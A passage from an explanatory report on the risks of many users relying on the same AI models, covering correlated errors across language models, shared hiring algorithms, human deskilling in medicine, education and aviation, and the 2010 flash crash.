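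With these numbers, the trap exists only in a narrow range, when the algorithm puts A first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Below that range, only one firm would use the algorithm, and above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that both gain from sharing it. The loss is also small, at 1.3 percentage points here and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. Some versions of the model have no trap. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and certain kinds of error, a firm can even do better by using its rival's list.

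*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms and rankings, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice as much as the outcome when each firm does what is best for itself. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that each ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

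Under those assumptions, the loss can be nearly half. For example, many firms might be choosing from a pool with one star, one candidate almost as good and a huge crowd of unsuitable ones. One algorithm always puts the star first and ranks everyone else at random, while another puts both good candidates at random places near the top. If all the firms used the second algorithm, they would hire both good candidates between them. But if the others all use the first, each firm does best by using it too, and the runner-up is almost never hired.

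Kleinberg and colleagues consider their result reassuring, and for ordinary hiring it probably is. It is less reassuring if the rankings are biased. If a ranking may be only 1 − δ times as likely to put a pair in the right order as in the wrong one, the ceiling rises from 2 to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². For a ranking that gets some pairs right half as often as wrong, the ceiling is 5. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

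### Do different models make different mistakes?

A market with many competing models would avoid most of these problems if the models erred independently, but early evidence suggested that they often don't. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often separate systems fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) credits them with supporting the idea that systems built from shared components exclude the same individuals. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues studied machine-learning systems already in use and also found homogeneous outcomes.

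*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, tested on 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, though neither company had disclosed a connection.

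Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and good models may choose the same ones, as good students do. But better models may not fix the problem, since more accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Those models are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for newer systems that grade work against a list of criteria. Two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and still did when the researchers switched to the vendors' more expensive versions. Shared training could explain this, but it's also possible that the judges all read the criteria too literally, or that the human graders disagreed among themselves.

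Even moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of having many models. If N models have equally large errors and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging them cancels only as much error as averaging this many independent models would:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the scores with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. By this formula, 20 models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction, which inflates the correlation.

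Correlated errors also weaken a common safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A hospital that checks one AI system's advice with another may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

### Similar answers to open questions

Different models may also give similar responses to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. 79% of the time, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For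 pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, where answers from 25 models appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also questioned the threshold of 0.8, since 20% to 32% of answers that expressed different ideas exceeded it simply because they responded to the same request.

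The effect is smaller after accounting for this criticism, but it remains. Answers to the same request still exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, and four out of five answers included a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so these studies don't show how much more varied human writers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which suggests that the sameness comes partly from how people use the models.

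*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 301 people and 16 language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some for giving a different answer. The models got only a written description of the reward. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

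| Goal | People | Copies of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models interpreted the task correctly and often reasoned that they should choose something obscure, but tended to choose the same obscure thing. Different models also gave matching answers more often than people did, 36% of the time when any answer would do. When the goal was to give different answers, copies of Google's Gemma 3 still matched 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

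Differing from a partner should in theory be the easier task. Anyone who picks at random from n options will differ with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. But two identical programs with no randomness will never differ when given the same input. Ballestero and colleagues improved the results by telling the models to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, but people still did better.

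In hiring, too, a firm gains by judging candidates differently from its rivals. Ballestero and colleagues work through a case in which two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same type of document, the share falls to 69%.

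### How a market responds to a consensus

If many customers chose the same supplier, its prices would rise or its order book would fill. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated this for road freight in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Fifty AI agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, each sent one load a day for 30 days, choosing among up to 20 haulage companies. Each agent named its top three companies, and the first with room took the load. Each company had a fixed daily capacity and adjusted its price in proportion to the gap between demand and capacity, so a company with twice as much demand as it could handle charged 10% more the next day.

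On the first day, up to 76% of OpenAI's agents chose the same company, which was also the most common first choice among agents using the other two models. This consensus then weakened because, under the market's rules, the company filled up and became expensive. Some agents tried cheap newcomers with no customer ratings. These newcomers did the work, earned ratings and became established, although theories of reputation predict that companies without a record will struggle to get one.

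The remaining concentration depended largely on what the agents could see. When each agent saw only a few randomly chosen companies, demand stayed spread out. It became much more concentrated when each agent saw more than about ten, except among agents built on Anthropic's Claude. Showing agents each company's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the customers' gains. Splitting the agents among three AI vendors made no clear difference, as one would expect if the agents' preferences were correlated.

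The simulation leaves out much of real freight, and in it a company's quality had no effect on whether loads arrived safely. A simple scoring formula with no language model also produced strong concentration, so part of the consensus may come from everyone wanting the same good offer. Ezaki and colleagues nevertheless identify a mechanism that one-off tests miss, in which a consensus breaks up when crowding is visible and harms those who join it.

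### The case that monoculture excludes no extra people

The usual moral objection to monoculture is that it can shut someone out of every opportunity at once. For example, one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, an American job applicant. He later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the 2021 model, replies that monoculture doesn't change how many people end up without a job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Someone rejected by one firm can still get work at the next, because the person the first firm hired has left the pool. The objection to monoculture seems convincing only if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, but then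 using a variety of algorithms would somehow have to create more jobs.

They illustrate this with two firms that each hire one of three candidates, with no information about how the algorithms rank people, so every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and C comes last and misses out in two of them. With separate algorithms there are 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out in the six pairs where the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, and in the six where the first hires B and the second prefers A to C. That makes 12 out of 36, so each candidate misses out one time in three under either system.

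A shared algorithm might still harm a particular group, since one algorithm seems more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to all be biased against the same one. But a group can also miss out when no algorithm ranks its members last, for example if every firm ranks them second behind a different favourite. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one is worse than using a mixture. If none is, a shared algorithm can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find when all decisions come from one ranking.

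Variety doesn't guarantee that people take turns missing out, either. Suppose two firms each hire one person. One firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so B gets no job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B misses out again. If the firms had shared a single ranking and it reversed, whoever missed out the first year would get a job the second.

Simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides, depending on what is held fixed. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But when the number of jobs was fixed, applicants who found work got employers they liked better if all firms used one model. Being able to apply widely was also less of an advantage.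 Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to get a job under a shared model, compared with seven times as likely under independent random rankings.

Hedden and Raghavan say that an interview is usually worth little unless it leads to a job. That is fair if we are counting how many people have work. It doesn't excuse what happened to Behm, but the fault there is that an algorithm penalises an illness. Using a mixture of algorithms would make that fault less consistent, though not necessarily rarer.

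### Lost information and the case for combining models

Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection, that a society relying on one source of judgement may learn less. A recruitment website might stop showing someone's profile because the first few recruiters happened to scroll past it. Nobody would then hire the person, so there would be no evidence that hiding the profile was a mistake. With several separate systems, one might still have shown it.

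Hedden and Raghavan model a society choosing between two options of unknown quality. Each person picks whichever has done better so far, so an unlucky start can make people abandon the better option. If everyone shares all their information, one unlucky start can mislead the whole society. Separate groups each make their own early mistakes, and between them they explore more. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the shared system is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is better.

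The same worry applies to recommendations of films, music and news. Ezaki and colleagues cite 2024 simulations by Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon in which recommendation systems made what people consumed more alike over time. Real platforms partly avoid this problem by deliberately showing some items they expect to do less well. Users with unusual tastes also help, because their choices provide information about items most people would ignore.

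Research could narrow in a similar way if many laboratories asked the same model what to study. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to prevent this in drug discovery, where only one company can patent a compound, so its rivals have a reason to look elsewhere. They seem right about the incentive, but the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues suggests that AI agents can recognise a reason to differ and still make the same choice. Companies may therefore have to add some randomness to their choices.

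As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose combining many models into one, called an ensemble, for everyone to use. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates under three systems. Firms sharing an ensemble, which averaged everyone's estimates, hired the best people. Firms with separate estimates came a close second, and firms sharing a single estimate were further behind. In a second simulation, where firms hired repeatedly and learned from the results, those sharing an ensemble again hired better people than those with separate systems.

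They acknowledge that an ensemble may be hard to build because someone would have to collect each firm's information and keep paying for it. Its advantage also depends on the models making independent errors. In the hiring simulation, each estimate had a typical error of 0.5. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces that to about 0.16, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.65, as in the CV test, it falls only to about 0.41. The same correlation also weakens the case for having firms use different models.

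### When there is no fixed number of places

The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to medical diagnosis. One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's, so a shared error increases the number of people harmed. Suppose a tool misses a certain cancer in 10% of patients who have it, and everyone gets a second opinion from a clinic whose tool is equally accurate. If the tools err independently, both miss the cancer in 1% of these patients. If both clinics use the same model, both miss it in 10%, and the second opinion falsely reassures those patients. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work for this kind of reason.

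Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the total amount of credit as roughly fixed, which is reasonable in a normal year. But in a crisis, lenders that use similar models can all cut back together, leaving fewer loans for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed.

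The rebuttal also does not address sudden failures that hit every user at once. It covers exclusion, people's control over their prospects, and information, all of which concern how well a system decides while it is working. An ensemble can make those decisions more accurate, but if everyone uses it through the same service, one bad update can still affect them all. In hiring, such a failure could keep every firm from filling its vacancies that month, even if the number of vacancies is fixed.

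Prices can't be relied on to break up a shared error either, although they did in the freight market. A popular haulage company becomes expensive, which gives its customers a reason to leave. But a diagnostic model doesn't become more expensive when it misses the same cancer in every clinic, and the clinics see no disagreement between their results that would alert them to the error.

Buying from a second vendor helps only if the second model makes different errors. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by chance in training, which can change when a model is retrained on the same data, from errors caused by gaps in the data. If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on that sample may fail the whole group, no matter which vendor sells it. Tripling the sample size cuts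 the chance of missing the group to about 5%.

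## What happens to human skill when an automated system does the work?

Human skill is both a check on automated systems and a fallback when they fail. A doctor may notice a cancer that every clinic's diagnostic model misses, and may be able to diagnose patients without the models if they stop working. But people keep most skills only by using them, and they use them less once a system does the work.

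### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators no longer do the routine work, but they have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

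Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an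 operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to supervise automated plants, who had learned by running them manually. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Her paper is a short argument with few measurements, and later evidence supports some parts better than others.

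### Unchecked errors, lost skills and missing experts

Overreliance is trust in a system beyond what its reliability warrants, so that its errors pass unchecked. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as something a person does on a particular occasion. For example, a programmer might accept insecure code from a model despite knowing enough to reject it. Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to do a task without the system. A broken training pipeline means that newcomers never acquire the ability. The three problems can occur together, but they need different remedies:

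| Problem | Example with a triage tool | Could the nurse cope if the tool stopped? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | A nurse who could have spotted a wrong ranking doesn't check it | Yes | Better checking |
| Deskilling | A nurse who used to triage by hand no longer can | Not until after some practice | Regular practice |
| Broken pipeline | A nurse has never triaged a patient without the tool | No | Full training |

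Even trained professionals can rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. In an experiment, people reading breast scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. These studies were small or artificial, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary care.

People can also rely on a system too little. In another trial in the review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently failed to use much of the model's good advice. They needed to know when it was right, and telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped with that. Judging the advice takes medical skill, so deskilling is likely to make both over-reliance and under-reliance more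 common.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After its introduction, the doctors worked with the tool on some days and without it on others. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

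The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something other than the tool may have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits.

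The results with the tool switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the tool couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

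Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
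| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had been learning for well over a year by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

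Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may fade once doctors no longer expect help, which would make it a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. In that case a hospital could probably cope with a long outage, but its doctors might perform poorly on the first day.

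### Students and programmers

The evidence on how newcomers acquire skills is firmer, because studies of learning are larger than the colonoscopy studies and many of them randomly assign people to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI tutors at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints, and some without AI.

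The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48%, but when they later sat an exam without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of pupils who had never had AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice, but their exam grades were not clearly different from those of pupils who had never had AI.

Much shorter use can have a similar effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

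| How people had worked | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|
| No assistant available | 77% |
| Assistant available, all users | 71% |
| Asked it for answers | 65% |
| Asked it for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Said they did not use it | 89% |

Only the first two rows compare randomly assigned groups. The other rows group people by how they chose to use the assistant, and more motivated people may have chosen differently. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap probably reflects missed practice and less willingness to try. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and people might persist longer when more is at stake.

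Professionals learning something new can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, as reported in Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic, which published the trial, sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

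*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found the opposite. In that trial, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Probably only about seven students had it do their writing, and they produced better essays on the day but not a week later.

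One reason for the difference may be that every student had the same amount of time. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading, but outside a laboratory they could have stopped early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial maths platform to study what happened when nobody controlled the time. According to Fan's summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised work.

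Other results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment that found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit, and warns that the trials that found harm don't establish that the loss of skill lasts. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding learning across a whole population. The trials that measure skill are small, and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it.

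### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

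Precise control seems to need regular practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This fits Bainbridge's warning that experienced operators can become inexperienced again, though simulator tests can't show how often lost skill leads to accidents.

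The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how little time people can have to recover a skill when automation stops working. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

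### How a whole society loses its fallback

In the example of three hospitals that share a triage tool, a hospital closes whenever the tool is down. But a hospital whose nurses can triage by hand could stay open. The table uses the earlier figures, in which the tool is down on 1% of days and the cost is 1, 4 or 100 when one, two or three hospitals close. Each hospital is assumed to cope or fail independently.

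| Chance that a hospital can cope by hand | How often all three close | Expected daily harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 day in 100,000 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 1 day in 800 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 1 day in 137 | 0.74 |
| 0% | 1 day in 100 | 1 |

Manual skill therefore greatly reduces the harm in this example. If each hospital has a 90% chance of coping manually, the shared tool causes less harm than the three separate tools did without any fallback (about 0.06 a day).

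But hospitals that adopt the same tool in the same year will probably lose the skill at about the same time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all three can cope and a 10% chance that none can. Each hospital is as well prepared as in the top row, but the expected harm is 0.1, about 22 times as high, because lost skill can now make all three fail at once.

Staff cuts can remove the human fallback even if the remaining staff stay skilled. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A health service could use the time saved for other patients, or it could employ fewer radiologists. If it employed fewer and the AI system then failed, there might not be enough radiologists to read all the scans, however skilled they were.

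Manual procedures lapse too. A nurse who remembers how to triage on paper still needs the forms, an up-to-date phone list and colleagues who know the same routine. Once a hospital stops using paper triage, it has little reason to maintain these, and managers may not discover what is missing until an outage.

The supply of new specialists can fail more slowly and with less warning. Suppose it takes ten years to train a specialist, who then works for 30 years, and employers stop taking trainees because AI does the junior work. For ten years the number of specialists stays the same, because people already in training continue to qualify. It then falls by a thirtieth of its original level each year. If employers start training again after five years of decline, when a sixth of the specialists have gone, half will have gone by the time the first new trainees qualify ten years later.

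Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that AI can hide a loss of skill while it is happening. Managers see plausible output, conclude that they have replaced the skill behind it and hire fewer people. Checking the output takes more work than they expected, experienced staff leave with knowledge that nobody wrote down, and fewer juniors get the chance to learn from them. Nobody in this account acts in bad faith, because the savings appear before the harm does.

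Rohde offers an argument without new data and extends it from software to other professions by analogy. Some of the evidence about AI's weaknesses in large software projects is out of date, but the argument about training doesn't depend on those weaknesses, since even an excellent system can go offline. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that good output hides lost skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's scores with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it.

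Evidence about jobs is still limited. Fan points to early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI, but those firms may have had other reasons to hire less. Fewer junior jobs also would not necessarily mean fewer experts if people can learn in another way. Simulators and AI tutors might replace some of the practice that junior work provided, but nobody has yet followed newcomers for long enough to find out.

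### When a lost skill matters

People have given up many skills without regret. Calculators have made most adults slower at mental arithmetic, and few suffer for it. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this example but argue that language models are different. A calculator is highly reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and errors usually do little harm. A language model can weaken writing, judgement and critical reasoning all at once, and people need those abilities to notice its mistakes.

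As models become more reliable, they will need less checking, and it would be wasteful to train thousands of people to do a job slightly worse than a model that hardly ever errs. But a power cut, a faulty update or a supplier's bankruptcy can still put an accurate model out of service. When that happens, people need to be able to keep essential services going, even if they do it less well than the model.

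Aviation provides a stronger objection, because flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation was one cause, along with better engines, navigation and training. It would be a mistake to give up most of this improvement so that pilots could practise more. Airlines avoided this choice by paying for simulators and regular pilot tests while they automated. A tax office or a hospital that buys an AI system is under much less pressure to keep training and testing its staff.

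A tool can also be worth having even if it does weaken skill. If it raises performance by g when it is on, lowers unaided performance by l, and is off for a fraction f of the time, the average change is

(1 − f) × g − f × l

In randomised trials of colonoscopy, AI raises detection by about 8.1 percentage points. If AI caused the whole Polish drop, doctors used to working with it lose 6 points when it is off. Detection would then improve on average unless the tool were off more than 57% of the time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may already have lost some skill. If the true gain over doctors' performance before AI is only 2.1 points, the limit falls to about 26% of the time, which is still far more downtime than any ordinary outage would cause.

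Averages are a poor guide to emergencies, however. The harm from an outage depends roughly on

h × min(D, R)

where h is the harm for each hour without the service, D is how long the system is down and R is how long people need to recover the skill. For mental arithmetic, h is tiny and another calculator is usually nearby. For colonoscopy, h is small because an adenoma normally takes years to become cancer, so most patients can wait. For emergency triage, h is large, and for an aircraft in flight it is so large that even a few minutes can be too long. A lost skill therefore matters most when the system can fail, people can't wait and the skill is slow to return. If the system is wrong but still running, D lasts until somebody notices, which could take months if nobody has the skill to recognise the error.

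### What preserves skill

Manual practice is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The pilot studies support regular practice but suggest it should include navigation and finding faults as well as handling the controls. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

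Sessions with AI switched off are easy to arrange, but the evidence that they preserve skill is unclear. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the drop, working without it about half the time did not prevent it. If the waiting list or the workload caused the drop, the study provides little evidence about whether such sessions work. Sessions should probably be more frequent for skills that take a year to relearn than for those that return within a day. Unannounced sessions would also show managers whether staff can cope without AI.

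Another approach is to make people think before they see an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. The experiment measured whether people accepted wrong advice, so it doesn't show that deciding first preserves a skill for years.

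For learners, the best-supported design is an AI that leaves most of the work to the person. In the Turkish trial, hints prevented most of the harm. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them, and they improved substantially. But making the work harder doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only questions to reflect on often failed to improve their work, and a mixture of questions and direct advice led to the most revisions.

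## Can automated systems that are each sensible destabilise one another?

People can take over from an automated system only if they have time. When systems react to one another in fractions of a second, damage can spread before anyone understands what is happening, even if each system is doing what its owner wanted. Finance has the longest record of such episodes because exchanges automated trading decades ago.

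### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points and ended the day down 348. Staff at two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, spent almost five months reconstructing the events. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* describes the chain reaction they found among trading programs that mostly followed simple rules.

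Worries about government debt in Europe had already made investors nervous that day. At 2.32 pm, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

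High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for only seconds, were among the first buyers. They avoid large holdings, so they soon began to sell too, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

All this trading made the original program sell faster. If high-frequency traders traded one contract among themselves ten times, volume rose by ten and the program sold roughly one more. The program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but much of the volume came from traders trying to sell what they had just bought. Other buyers withdrew, and the value of outstanding orders to buy E-Minis fell to less than 1% of its level that morning.

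At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. But a second crisis had started in individual shares, where many firms' own safeguards had stopped their trading programs because prices were moving so strangely. With few real offers left, some trades went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, such as one cent or $100,000 a share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

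Most of these decisions were reasonable on their own. The high-frequency traders limited their losses, and the firms that stopped trading avoided acting on prices that might have been wrong. The investment firm's choice is harder to defend, because it could have set its program to slow down when the price fell. There may also have been some deliberate manipulation. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing large orders he intended to cancel, and US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. Even so, the investment firm and Sarao could have done little damage if the other programs had kept buying.

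### Safer banks and a more dangerous system

Firms can also become fragile together over years if each makes the same prudent choice. Nicholas Beale and colleagues (2011) examined this problem in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank becomes safer by spreading its money over several investments, but if every bank chooses the same investments, they can all fail at the same time.

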